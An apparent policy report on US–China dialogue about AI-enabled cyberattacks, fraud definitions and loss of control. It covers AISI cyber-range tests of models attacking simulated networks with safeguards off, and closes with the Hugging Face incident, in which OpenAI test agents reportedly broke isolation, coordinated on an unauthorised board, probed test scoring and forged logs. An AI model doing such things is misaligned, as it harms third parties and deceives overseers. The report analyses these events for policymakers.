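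The accusation resembles what Americans say about the Chinese hacking group they call Volt Typhoon. Axios' *Beijing's hackers are playing the long game* (2025) cites experts who believe the group has established itself in American pipelines, railways, ports and water utilities so that it could attack them in a war over Taiwan. Each government accuses the other of preparing in peacetime to sabotage civilian systems.

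The most recent American accusation does involve an AI tool, called ARTEX. On 4 December the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers linked to China of using it to break into systems connected to the FBI and the Agriculture Department. A Chinese engineer had released the tool that summer to help organisations defend themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. An FBI alert of 13 November had warned that intruders using ARTEX sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours, but it didn't connect the tool to these breaches or attribute them to China. Anyone can use ARTEX, and researchers had already found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. The Chinese embassy denied involvement.

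| Claim | What the source could observe | What it couldn't observe or hasn't shown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: GTG-1002 was a Chinese state group | What the hackers asked Claude to do, and what it did | Their use of other tools; it published no evidence for the link to the state |
| TeamT5: attacks more than doubled with AI | Scripts and logs from hackers' operations | Attacks it never detected; which model the hackers used in every case; it gives no starting figure |
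| US Justice Department: QTFY served Chinese state customers | The domains and the records it gathered for the court case | Whether the hackers entered every network on the list |
| US officials: hackers linked to China used ARTEX | The affected systems and any secret intelligence | The full extent of the breaches; they have not published the evidence for the link to China |
| China's Ministry of State Security: the NSA attacked the time centre | The centre's own systems and any secret intelligence | What the intruders intended to do later; outsiders can't inspect the machines |

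All five claims could be true. Anthropic has since become more cautious about one of them: *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls the GTG-1002 campaign "suspected state-sponsored". The evidence is a problem for the talks because it either belongs to a company or comes from an intelligence service that is itself a party to the dispute. Officials who open a meeting by demanding a confession in any of these cases will probably get the same denial that has already been reported in the press.

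### How far a small group could get

Both governments have long lived with espionage by the other, but they have more reason to cooperate if Cai is right that small groups are becoming more powerful. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an activist, several criminals and a state spy who each kept up campaigns against many victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The company concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. CyberScoop summarised the finding as state hackers losing their skill advantage over lone criminals. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they show what is possible but give little indication of how common it is.

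The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides more controlled evidence. It builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and lets a model attack them without human help. The first range that a model completed, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newest, Zero Energy, represents a well-protected company that does sensitive research, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

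| Results published in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
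| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed; a technical fault cut another short |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April and May figures come from AISI and its later update, and the run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute had spent five months building the network and that a model solved it the first time anyone used it.

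A criminal can't yet get the same result for $168. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the safeguards that make the public models refuse such work. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to detect and respond to the intruder. The testers had also turned off one of the operating system's defences for technical reasons, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

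However, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might have improved the results, and AISI's staff told readers to treat them "as a floor, not a ceiling". Control over the strongest models is therefore the main thing keeping these abilities from criminal groups, which is one reason why Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. This protection would fail if someone stole such a model, or if a company released an open-weight model that was equally good at hacking. Neither Washington nor Beijing could then assume that only a state could break into a well-defended bank or ministry.

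### The 2015 promise on commercial theft

The two governments have negotiated a limit on hacking before. On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise applied to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

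Under this wording, a government could deny that it had "knowingly" supported a hacker, and an accuser had to show what the thief intended to do with the material. The wording did not cover espionage for national security. Earlier that year, the United States had disclosed the theft of records on some 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency. American officials suspected China. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that one had to salute the Chinese for it and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same given the chance.

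The two governments set up a regular dialogue alongside the promise. The US attorney general and secretary of homeland security led the American side, and an official of ministerial rank led the Chinese side. They were to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each country answered the other's requests for help with malicious activity online. In 2016 officials set up a hotline for taking stalled requests to a higher level. It was mainly a tool for police cooperation rather than a line for presidents in a crisis. The dialogue met in December 2015 and twice in 2016. The Trump administration replaced it with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and promised to keep using the hotline. That dialogue then lapsed, and neither government is known to have published a record of the hotline's use.

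The best-known measurement of the effect is *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed operated from China or served Chinese state interests, and counted 262 intrusions since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. The number of networks where these groups were active fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise.

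Several explanations fit this pattern. One is American pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and shortly before the 2015 summit the Obama administration signalled that it was considering sanctions. Another is that Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which made it riskier for officers to steal for private customers. The hacking may also have become harder to see. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, by groups it already knew, and some of the work may have moved from the military to the more careful Ministry of State Security and its contractors.

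FireEye did not attribute the decline to the promise alone, and its figures can't show how much each cause contributed. The timing suggests that earlier American pressure and the Chinese reorganisation explain at least part of it. The decline also extended to 25 countries besides the United States, as one would expect if the cause lay inside China. The promise may still have helped, because the threat of sanctions gave Beijing a reason to make it and then to avoid breaking it too openly.

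The improvement didn't last. In October 2015 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to China had tried to break into the networks of seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies, beginning the day after the announcement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with working in association with China's Ministry of State Security to steal data from companies in at least a dozen countries. China rejected the charges. The trade war had also sharply worsened relations by then, so Beijing had less to lose from breaking the agreement.

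Limits on the targets or purposes of cyberattacks would be easier to check than a promise not to use AI in them, and they would still apply when the tools change. A victim often can't tell whether a person or an AI agent typed the commands. The 2015 promise forbade hacking for a particular purpose, and the hacking it covered mostly hit private companies, which could hire investigators and sometimes see a competitor bring out a suspiciously similar product.

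### A break-in at a power company

Suppose a regional American power company discovers that an intruder has entered its office network and copied documents about its substations. Power has not been interrupted. The connection runs through rented servers in a third country, and some of the traffic leads back to China. The intruder used ARTEX and worked faster than a person could. It could be a criminal group, an AI agent that has gone beyond its instructions, or a unit of the Chinese state. A Chinese grid company could face the same problem with the countries reversed.

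The first evidence the company's engineers see does little to show who is responsible for the attack. Its speed shows that AI did much of the work, but the tool is publicly available, and criminals and spies both route their traffic through other people's machines. The choice of victim isn't conclusive either, because criminals also attack energy companies. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the charging of electric cars in its customers' homes.

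| Evidence | Criminal group | Agent exceeding its instructions | State unit | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens after the break-in | A ransom demand, or stolen data for sale | Actions that serve some unrelated task, with no demand | A long, quiet stay and interest in the control systems | The power company |
| Instructions to the AI | Find data that will sell | A task that never mentioned the company, or forbade what the agent did | Enter this company, or companies like it | The AI company, or whoever ran the model |
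| Accounts and payments | Money that leads to known criminals | An account that belongs to a developer or testing team | A contractor or front company with state customers | Cloud companies, banks and police |
| Other victims | Anyone able to pay | Few or none, and the activity ends when someone stops the agent | Organisations that interest one government | Security companies and intelligence services |

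The instructions given to an agent are the best evidence of whether it disobeyed its operator. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could see people approve the move from examining a network to breaking into it. Investigators often have much less evidence. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a record of one agent's attack in May 2026 and found no further input from its operator after the first task. This shows that the agent could continue by itself, but not that it disobeyed. The operator may have wanted exactly what it did, or may have given orders that the investigators couldn't recover. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no AI company has a record of the instructions.

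The three possibilities can also overlap. According to American prosecutors, QTFY was a private contractor with state customers, and such a company could also rob victims for its own profit. A state unit could leave a false ransom note to make its attack look criminal. An AI agent that a state unit had sent to spy on a ministry could enter a power company's connected network without being told to. The Chinese government would then be responsible for the operation but might be as surprised as the Americans by the second intrusion.

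Attribution (establishing who is responsible, and with what confidence) therefore proceeds in stages. The company may know within hours which machines the intruder used. Identifying the account holder may take days and require cooperation from companies abroad. Evidence of who gave the orders can take months to emerge, if it emerges at all, and often comes from intelligence that the government can't reveal. If an American official knows that a particular Chinese unit is responsible because the NSA reads its messages, the official can't say so without losing access to them.

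In the first hours, Washington could tell Beijing when the intrusion was discovered, what kind of company was affected, whether anyone had lost power, and which addresses in China some of the traffic came from. It could ask Beijing to preserve the records and find out whether any company had lost track of an agent. It should add that it had not yet decided who was responsible. It would be wise to withhold the weakness that let the intruder in, the method of detection and any intelligence on Chinese units. If a Chinese state unit was responsible, even the addresses would warn it that the Americans had found it, so the defenders should secure their evidence before Washington shares them, unless the delay would endanger people.

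Beijing could safely confirm that it had received the message and told the hosting company to keep its records. It could also say whether a Chinese developer had reported a runaway agent, or whether the police had closed an account. A statement that no Chinese unit was involved would be worth little, because a guilty government would say the same. The Americans could check a more specific answer. If Beijing said that a Chinese company's agent had caused the intrusion and that the company had stopped it, the activity at the power company should end. An honest government may need time to find this out, given that OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack on Hugging Face from the victim.

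### What the two governments could exchange

The talks could most easily begin with attacks by criminals. As with fraud, most of the useful information concerns accounts and suspects. Requests for help under the 2015 arrangement concerned the same kind of information. An American proposal that AI laboratories police themselves and share warnings would add information that governments don't have.

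Shortly before Xi's visit in 2015, Chinese authorities arrested several people whom they blamed for the theft of the American personnel records, the Washington Post reported that December. China's official news agency described the theft as an ordinary crime. The Americans could not establish whether those arrested were the real culprits, and many still believed the thieves had worked for the Chinese state. The two governments would therefore do better to start with cases in which neither suspects the other, such as a gang that has extorted money from hospitals in both countries.

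Warnings of software flaws would be more valuable and much riskier. An attacker can exploit a flaw until the manufacturer fixes it and customers install the fix. AI has helped both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, and the two countries use much of the same software. A timely warning could protect thousands of organisations, but the recipient could also use it to attack any that had not yet installed the fix.

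China's reporting rule is a concrete example of this danger for the American side. Under regulations that took effect on 1 September 2021, companies that provide network products in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, which is often less time than the manufacturer needs to fix it. The rules also forbid anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's manufacturer. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to the American foundation that maintains it without promptly telling the ministry. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the business.

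*Sleight of Hand* (Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, Atlantic Council, 2023) traced the reports from the industry ministry through China's computer emergency response centre to bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule probably helped explain why Chinese state groups were using more previously unknown flaws. This evidence is circumstantial, because Chinese hackers also find flaws themselves and no outsider has shown that a particular report led to a particular attack. But American officials have to act without that proof when they decide whether to warn a Chinese company about an unfixed flaw in one of its products. The law obliges the company to inform the state, and the US agency that gave the warning can't know who will read the report.

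Chinese officials also have reasons for distrust. The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a security flaw or keep it for its own operations. In 2017 criminals and spies obtained an attack tool that researchers widely attribute to the NSA. The tool helped spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world, including in Chinese universities and petrol stations. A Chinese official could doubt that Washington would pass on everything it knew, even though American law doesn't oblige companies to report new flaws to an intelligence ministry.

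The two sides could avoid most of this risk by sharing fixes instead of flaws. Once a manufacturer has released an update, one government can tell the other that criminals are already exploiting the flaw and that hospitals should install the update that day. Such a warning would come later than a secret one, but it would only add urgency to information that is already public. The two governments could also agree to encourage manufacturers to release important fixes in both countries at the same time.

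Protecting hospitals and power grids would require both governments to restrain themselves. In 2015 both accepted a United Nations report that said states should not violate their legal obligations by intentionally damaging critical infrastructure through cyber operations. The accusations about Volt Typhoon and the time centre suggest that each government thinks the other still considers it acceptable to prepare for such attacks. Private talks may achieve slightly more than public statements. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that a Chinese official had linked intrusions into American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva the previous December. The Americans present took his indirect remarks as an admission and a warning, but Beijing still denies the intrusions in public.

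Hospitals are a more promising subject for agreement than power grids. Spies may want medical records, but neither government gains much in peacetime from shutting down a hospital, and each would suffer serious political damage if others proved that it had. Power grids also supply military bases and arms factories, so military planners will be reluctant to give them up as wartime targets. They would find it easier to accept a promise not to cause blackouts in peacetime than a promise to stay out of the grid's networks, but the other side would detect a violation only once a blackout had begun.

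The US and Chinese governments could each order their hackers to keep autonomous AI agents out of hospital networks and grid control systems altogether. This would be in each government's own interest, because if an agent damaged one of these systems by mistake, the damage would look like a deliberate attack. Neither government would have to reveal what its hackers do elsewhere, and the order would be useful even if the other government never gave one.

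## Defining AI-enabled fraud

The two governments have less to hide from each other about fraud than about hacking, but they would have to agree on what makes a fraud AI-enabled. Officials in a dialogue on AI need a shared definition, even though police can arrest a swindler without one, because if each side counts different cases, their figures and requests for help won't match.

### How AI enters a fraud

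A fraudster has to find victims, win their trust and get them to pay, and AI can help at every stage. Software can search leaked personal data and social media for people who have savings and live alone. A language model can write the first message and a script for the weeks that follow. It can translate both, so a worker who speaks only Mandarin can court a victim in Ohio. It can also hold the conversation itself.

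The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes investment scammers who use AI to quickly produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its target. Some scammers run fake investment clubs and show their members generated videos of celebrities or chief executives recommending the scheme. Others imitate an executive's emails or voice to order the company's staff to make a payment, a fraud known as business email compromise.

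Voice-cloning software copies a voice from a short recording, which a criminal can often find online. The caller types or speaks a sentence, and the victim hears what sounds like a grandson saying he has been in an accident. Americans reported losing more than $5 million to such "distress" calls in 2025. Criminals can fake video too. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, paid out about $25 million after a video call on which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were fakes.

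The FBI also describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, where their lip movements don't quite match the sound. These applicants generally want access to the employer's network more than money, so one agency could record the case as fraud and another as the start of a cyberattack.

### What the official figures count

IC3 received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26 percent more than the year before. It labelled 22,364 of the complaints "AI related", with losses of $893 million. The FBI's comparison with earlier years for victims over 60 shows that it did not use this label in 2023 or 2024, so a trend cannot yet be measured.

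| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses labelled "AI related" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
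| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The label means only that the complaint refers to AI, not that an investigator confirmed its use. The FBI thinks the investment figure understates the problem, because many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Someone fooled by a good fake voice, for example, has no reason to mention AI. The label can also cover fraud committed without AI. In 2024 the US commodities regulator warned of fraudsters who promise profits from AI trading programs. Someone who lost money to one of them would probably mention AI in the complaint, even if the program never existed and people ran the whole scheme.

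*China, U.S., UAE police jointly arrest 276 suspects in Dubai fraud crackdown* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Chinese police solved 258,000 telecom fraud cases in 2025 and intercepted 3.6 billion fraudulent calls and 3.3 billion text messages. These figures measure police work. They do not include victims' losses or the number of cases that involved AI, and one solved case may have many victims, so they cannot show which country suffers more. The American figure counts AI involvement only when victims mention it, and any estimate for China has to be inferred.

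### What the law requires

American prosecutors mainly use the federal law on wire fraud. They have to prove that the defendant took part in a scheme to obtain money or property by deceit, intended to defraud, and used electronic communications across a state or national border. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank. The same rules apply whether a computer or a human mimic produced the voice on the telephone.

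China's Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, covers anyone who uses telecommunications or network technology to cheat people out of property remotely. This definition doesn't depend on AI either. The larger difference is that the Chinese law makes telephone companies, banks and internet platforms responsible for preventing fraud. They have to check who their customers are, watch for suspicious accounts and block them. The law also applies to Chinese citizens who commit fraud abroad and to foreigners who target people in China. The heaviest penalties come from the general criminal code, which allows life imprisonment for the largest frauds.

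China also regulates the false material itself. Since September 2025, companies that generate synthetic content have had to put a visible or audible label on material that might mislead the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn their users. The rules also ban maliciously removing or forging labels. Criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers will leave the labels out, but the rules may still help investigators, who can prove that someone removed a label without first finding a victim.

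The United States has no general federal labelling duty of this kind. California has passed a law requiring large AI providers to embed hidden markings and offer a tool for detecting them. Its main requirements are due to take effect in August 2026.

Other changes in 2026 affected related areas of law. China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January and includes a general article on AI that promises support for research and closer supervision of risks. Since May, an American law has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps people blackmailed with such images but doesn't change the law on fraud. The FBI cites a recent executive order against cybercrime, fraud and foreign scam centres. The order can change what agencies work on, but it can't create a new crime.

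A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in November 2025 would raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI. If it became law, courts would have to decide how much use of AI is enough for the higher penalties to apply.

### Three possible definitions

The broadest definition covers any fraud in which the criminal used AI. A narrower one requires AI to have been essential to the deception. The narrowest covers only fraud that an AI system largely conducted by itself.

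| Case | AI was used | AI was essential to the deception | An AI system largely conducted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person demands a ransom using a cloned voice | Yes | Yes, if the family paid because they recognised the voice | No |
| People run an investment scam with machine-written messages | Yes | Usually not; perhaps if they couldn't write the victim's language | No |
| A trader posts a fabricated video of an official and profits when a share price moves | Yes | Probably | No |

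None of the three cases meets the narrowest definition, although a newspaper would probably call each one an AI crime. The ransom call would qualify if the AI system itself called the family, answered their questions and told them where to send the money.

The broadest definition is easy to state but will soon cover nearly all online fraud, because email programs and phones now include AI tools that write and translate. Officials who used it would then learn nothing they couldn't learn from ordinary fraud statistics.

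It is hard to prove that AI was "essential" to a fraud, because almost any fraud could have been committed without it. Before voice cloning existed, criminals staged kidnapping hoaxes with an accomplice sobbing in the background. In August 2000, a 23-year-old Californian sent out a forged press release about Emulex, a technology company. Its shares lost more than half their value within the hour, and he made about $240,000. Investigators could ask more narrowly whether the victim paid, or the market moved, because an AI-made voice, face or recording seemed genuine. They will often be able to tell from the victim's statement and the time of the payment. This test excludes AI-written love letters, because their readers believe the story regardless of who wrote it.

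Lack of evidence is the main obstacle to applying the narrowest definition. A victim who exchanged messages with a stranger for two months can't tell whether a person or a program was replying. As with hacking, the AI company may have a record, unless the criminals used an open-weight model.

The following 1,000 complaints are invented. They show how far the count depends on the definition.

| Invented group | Complaints | AI was used | AI was essential | AI system largely conducted it |
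|---|---|---|---|---|
| People did all the work | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People ran the scam; AI wrote or translated messages | 350 | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| People ran the scam with an AI-made voice, face or video | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| An AI system held most of a written conversation | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| An AI system held most of a conversation in a cloned voice | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 120 | 50 |

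If Washington used the broadest definition and Beijing the narrowest, Washington would report ten times as many cases from the same files. The narrowest definition also includes 30 written conversations that the middle one excludes, which a patient human swindler could have held just as convincingly. If these invented victims mentioned AI as often as the people who complained to the FBI in 2025, the official count would be about 22, and some of those cases might come from the group in which people did all the work.

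The two police forces could avoid arguing over a single definition by recording what AI did in each case. They could use a short form to record whether AI imitated a voice or face, wrote or translated messages, held the conversation, or chose the victims, with "unknown" as an option. Each government could then count the cases however it liked, and the other could recount them using its own definition. For the AI dialogue, the middle definition seems the most useful, because it picks out the frauds that better detection of fakes might prevent.

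### Where fraud meets political speech

Suppose three people make the same fake video of a finance minister announcing a new tax. The first has bet that share prices will fall, the second is a comedian, and the third wants to embarrass the minister before an election. Share prices may fall in all three cases, but only the first is clearly fraud.

American law gives the other two a good deal of protection. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled in the case of a man who lied about having won a medal. It held that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false, but distinguished such lies from lies told to obtain money. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, after a lawsuit by the maker of a parody ad imitating Kamala Harris's voice. An American official therefore can't promise Beijing to suppress false political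 videos as a class.

Chinese rules cover a much wider category. The regulations on synthetic content, in effect since January 2023, forbid using the technology to spread fake news or to produce material that harms the country's image or disturbs economic and social order. The comedian's video could violate them even if nobody lost any money. Chinese officials have reasons to want such material covered, since the spy chief Chen Yixin counts AI among the threats to the Party's political security. But Cai leaves false information off her list of subjects for the talks, though her essay mentions the manipulation of public opinion as a danger.

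The two governments could keep their disagreement out of the fraud work by limiting it to deception aimed at money or property. A government asking for help could then identify a victim and a loss, or the payment the suspect tried to obtain. A Chinese request based only on an offensive video would not qualify, so the United States could decline it without judging Chinese censorship.

### What the police have done together

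The best-documented joint operation took place in Dubai in April 2026. The Record's *US, China partner on scam center takedown in Dubai* traces it to the previous year, when numerous Americans complained to the FBI that they had lost money in cryptocurrency schemes. Agents followed the money to Dubai using financial records and information from Meta, and Dubai's police then led the raids. The IRS release *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (29 April 2026) credits "unprecedented cooperation" between the FBI, the Dubai police and China's Ministry of Public Security, and reports that they closed at least nine scam centres. Fox News' *Justice Department takes action against overseas scam centers targeting Americans* also names the Thai police as a partner. American prosecutors charged several of the alleged managers with wire fraud and money laundering.

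China announced the joint operation with US and UAE police on 17 May, two days after Trump left Beijing. Global Times' *Police of China, US and UAE conduct first joint operation* describes gangs that started online romances and then persuaded their victims to invest in cryptocurrency, but it doesn't mention AI. The raids are good evidence that Chinese and US police can work together on fraud, but not that the two countries can deal with AI's role in it.

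Repatriations provide less evidence of cooperation against fraud. Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026) reported the Ministry of Public Security's July list of the year's results with the United States. The United States had handed over two suspects, one wanted for drug smuggling and the other for kidnapping and murder, and China had returned an American wanted for violent crimes. None of the three was described as a fraud suspect. Global Times reported that Xi told Trump in November that cooperation against online fraud had "yielded positive results", but the main public example was still the Dubai operation.

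China cooperates against fraud far more with other countries than with the United States. Xinhua's *China, Madagascar launch first joint operation against telecom fraud* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 suspects were arrested and repatriated during the year, with help from countries such as Cambodia, Laos and Thailand. In September China also launched an international alliance against telecom and online fraud with 46 founding members, whose names Xinhua doesn't give. Under pressure in Southeast Asia, the gangs have moved to the Middle East, Africa and Central America. Malagasy officials sent a first group of 50 suspects to China on 8 September. An arrangement between only the United States and China would miss most of the places where the gangs now work.

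Many of the organisers have Chinese connections, so the subject could easily have become another accusation. Andrew Bailey, the FBI's co-deputy director, avoided this at a press briefing. Herald Globe's *"Chinese criminal enterprises" linked to "scam compounds throughout Southeast Asia and beyond"* reported him as saying that the FBI had found a clear link between Chinese criminal groups and the compounds, but no evidence that members of the Chinese government operated or directed them.

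### The Prince Group: one suspect and 127,271 bitcoin

Chen Zhi was born in Fujian, in southeastern China, became a Cambodian citizen in 2014 and founded the Prince Group, a conglomerate with interests from property to banking. In October 2025 American prosecutors in Brooklyn charged him with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that the group ran at least ten fortified compounds in Cambodia where trafficked workers used thousands of phones to control tens of thousands of fake accounts, according to *Byteing Back* (2026), a note for investors by the law firm Davis+Gilbert. The workers were told to choose profile pictures of women who were not "too beautiful", so that the accounts would look real.

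The prosecutors also moved to confiscate 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which the United States now holds. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China, which was conducting its own investigation. China and the United States have no extradition treaty, but the American confiscation case can continue without Chen because it is legally a case against the property.

Ownership of the bitcoin is in dispute. VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ*, a Vietnamese account, reports that hackers took 127,272 bitcoin from LuBian, the group's bitcoin-mining business, in December 2020. The United States is claiming almost exactly the same amount, and the Justice Department has never explained how it obtained the coins. In November 2025 a Chinese state agency that responds to computer viruses accused the United States of carrying out the theft.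 On 10 March Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the confiscation, denied many of the allegations and demanded an explanation. The prosecutors replied that he had no standing to claim the coins, and dozens of other parties want them too. The matching amounts suggest that these are the same bitcoin, but they don't show who took them in 2020.

The American complaint also alleges that Chen and his associates used political influence to protect the scams from law enforcement in several countries, including China's Ministry of Public Security and Ministry of State Security. The Bureau's *How a $15 Billion Fujian Scam Empire That Preyed on Americans* takes this to mean that officials inside the two ministries sold warnings of police raids. The passage it quotes alleges only that executives bribed "public officials" for such warnings, and does not give the officials' nationality. Even on the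 narrower reading, American prosecutors believe the Prince Group managed to shield its scams from the Ministry of Public Security. That ministry joined the FBI in Dubai and now holds the prosecutors' main suspect.

An ordinary fraud case has thus led to an accusation of state hacking and a suggestion of police corruption. Before the next case, the two governments could agree to preserve evidence for each other, whichever country makes the arrest, and to let victims from both countries claim a share of the confiscated money. They could do this without agreeing on who should try the suspect.

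The published allegations also describe the use of telephones, fake accounts and forced labour. If the scheme used nothing else, one of the largest fraud cases ever brought wouldn't count as AI-enabled under any of the three definitions.

### The UN convention

A treaty could eventually provide a common procedure. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime, which covers online fraud as well as hacking, in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. La Prensa's *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito*, a Honduran opinion column, explains its two most practical tools. One country can ask another to preserve electronic data quickly, before the formal request arrives, and each country keeps a contact point available around the clock. Both tools would help in fraud cases, where suspects can delete messages and move money in minutes.

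China has signed the convention. The United States is still reviewing the text and hasn't signed, according to *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills*, an article from the American free-speech organisation FIRE. By November 2026, 95 countries had signed and three had ratified, but the treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Qatar ratified first and Vietnam second, VietnamPlus' *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention* reported in April. These sources don't name the third country, so they don't establish whether China has ratified. The United States belongs to the older Budapest Convention on cybercrime but China doesn't, so that treaty is no substitute.

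FIRE objects mainly to the range of crimes covered. Countries can request electronic evidence about any "serious" crime, defined in the treaty as one that carries a sentence of at least four years. Many governments punish criticism that severely. FIRE cites a Malaysian bill on computer-generated content that falsely appears authentic, which carries up to seven years in prison. The offence requires an intent to break some other law, but the campaign group Article 19 fears that it could reach satire and journalism. Supporters answer that the treaty requires judicial or other oversight and respect for human rights. Wire fraud easily meets the four-year threshold, so a request about a cloned-voice ransom call wouldn't raise this problem. A smaller US–China arrangement limited to fraud could adopt the treaty's fast preservation of data and its contact points without the rest.

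### Whether fraud needs an AI dialogue

Fred Teng, the commentator who wants AI-enabled cybercrime on the agenda, argues in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) that AI makes fraud easier to commit on a large scale, and that the governments should share information on the misuse of AI. The two countries sometimes have the same victims. In November 2025 the FBI warned of criminals who impersonate American health insurers and Chinese police to cheat Chinese speakers living in the United States. Both governments would gain by stopping these criminals.

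The objection is that police already do this work. The Dubai raids took place before the presidents agreed to a dialogue on AI, and the two countries have had an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases in force since 2001. If the AI dialogue took over such cases, it would add another meeting and might expose investigations to disputes over chips.

Cooperating on fraud may also be harder than it looks. The Ministry of Public Security is the natural partner for the FBI, but *The Bureau* notes that Western governments accuse the ministry of running secret police stations abroad and pursuing the Communist Party's opponents. American officials would have to check that a fraud suspect wasn't actually a dissident. They can check each case, but this takes time, and a single mistake could discredit the whole arrangement.

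The objection is right about arrests, evidence and extradition, which should stay with the police, but it is weaker on new methods. Before any victim has complained, an AI company may notice that one customer is holding thousands of romantic conversations, and existing police channels weren't designed to pass on that kind of warning. The dialogue could also bring together specialists in deepfake detection. As a modest first task, the two governments could agree on the form for recording what AI did, try it for a year on closed cases, and compare the totals. If AI proved essential in only a few of those cases, they could return the subject to the police and use the time for something else.

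## Defining loss of control

The two governments could study the same event and disagree about whether it was a loss of control, because definitions of the term differ. Some cover any AI agent that departs from its instructions. Others cover only a system that people can't bring back under control without enormous losses, and there is no known case of that. With AI-enabled fraud, officials may disagree about how much AI must be involved, but they can at least agree that someone lost money.

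### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most useful test of a definition, because officials in both countries have followed it closely and the main facts are public. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be working in isolation. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and then acted to contain them.

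METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, investigated separately. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also from August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the test was scored. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported on 4 September that the agents also forged logs to hide what they had done. Nobody appears to have been hurt. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios.

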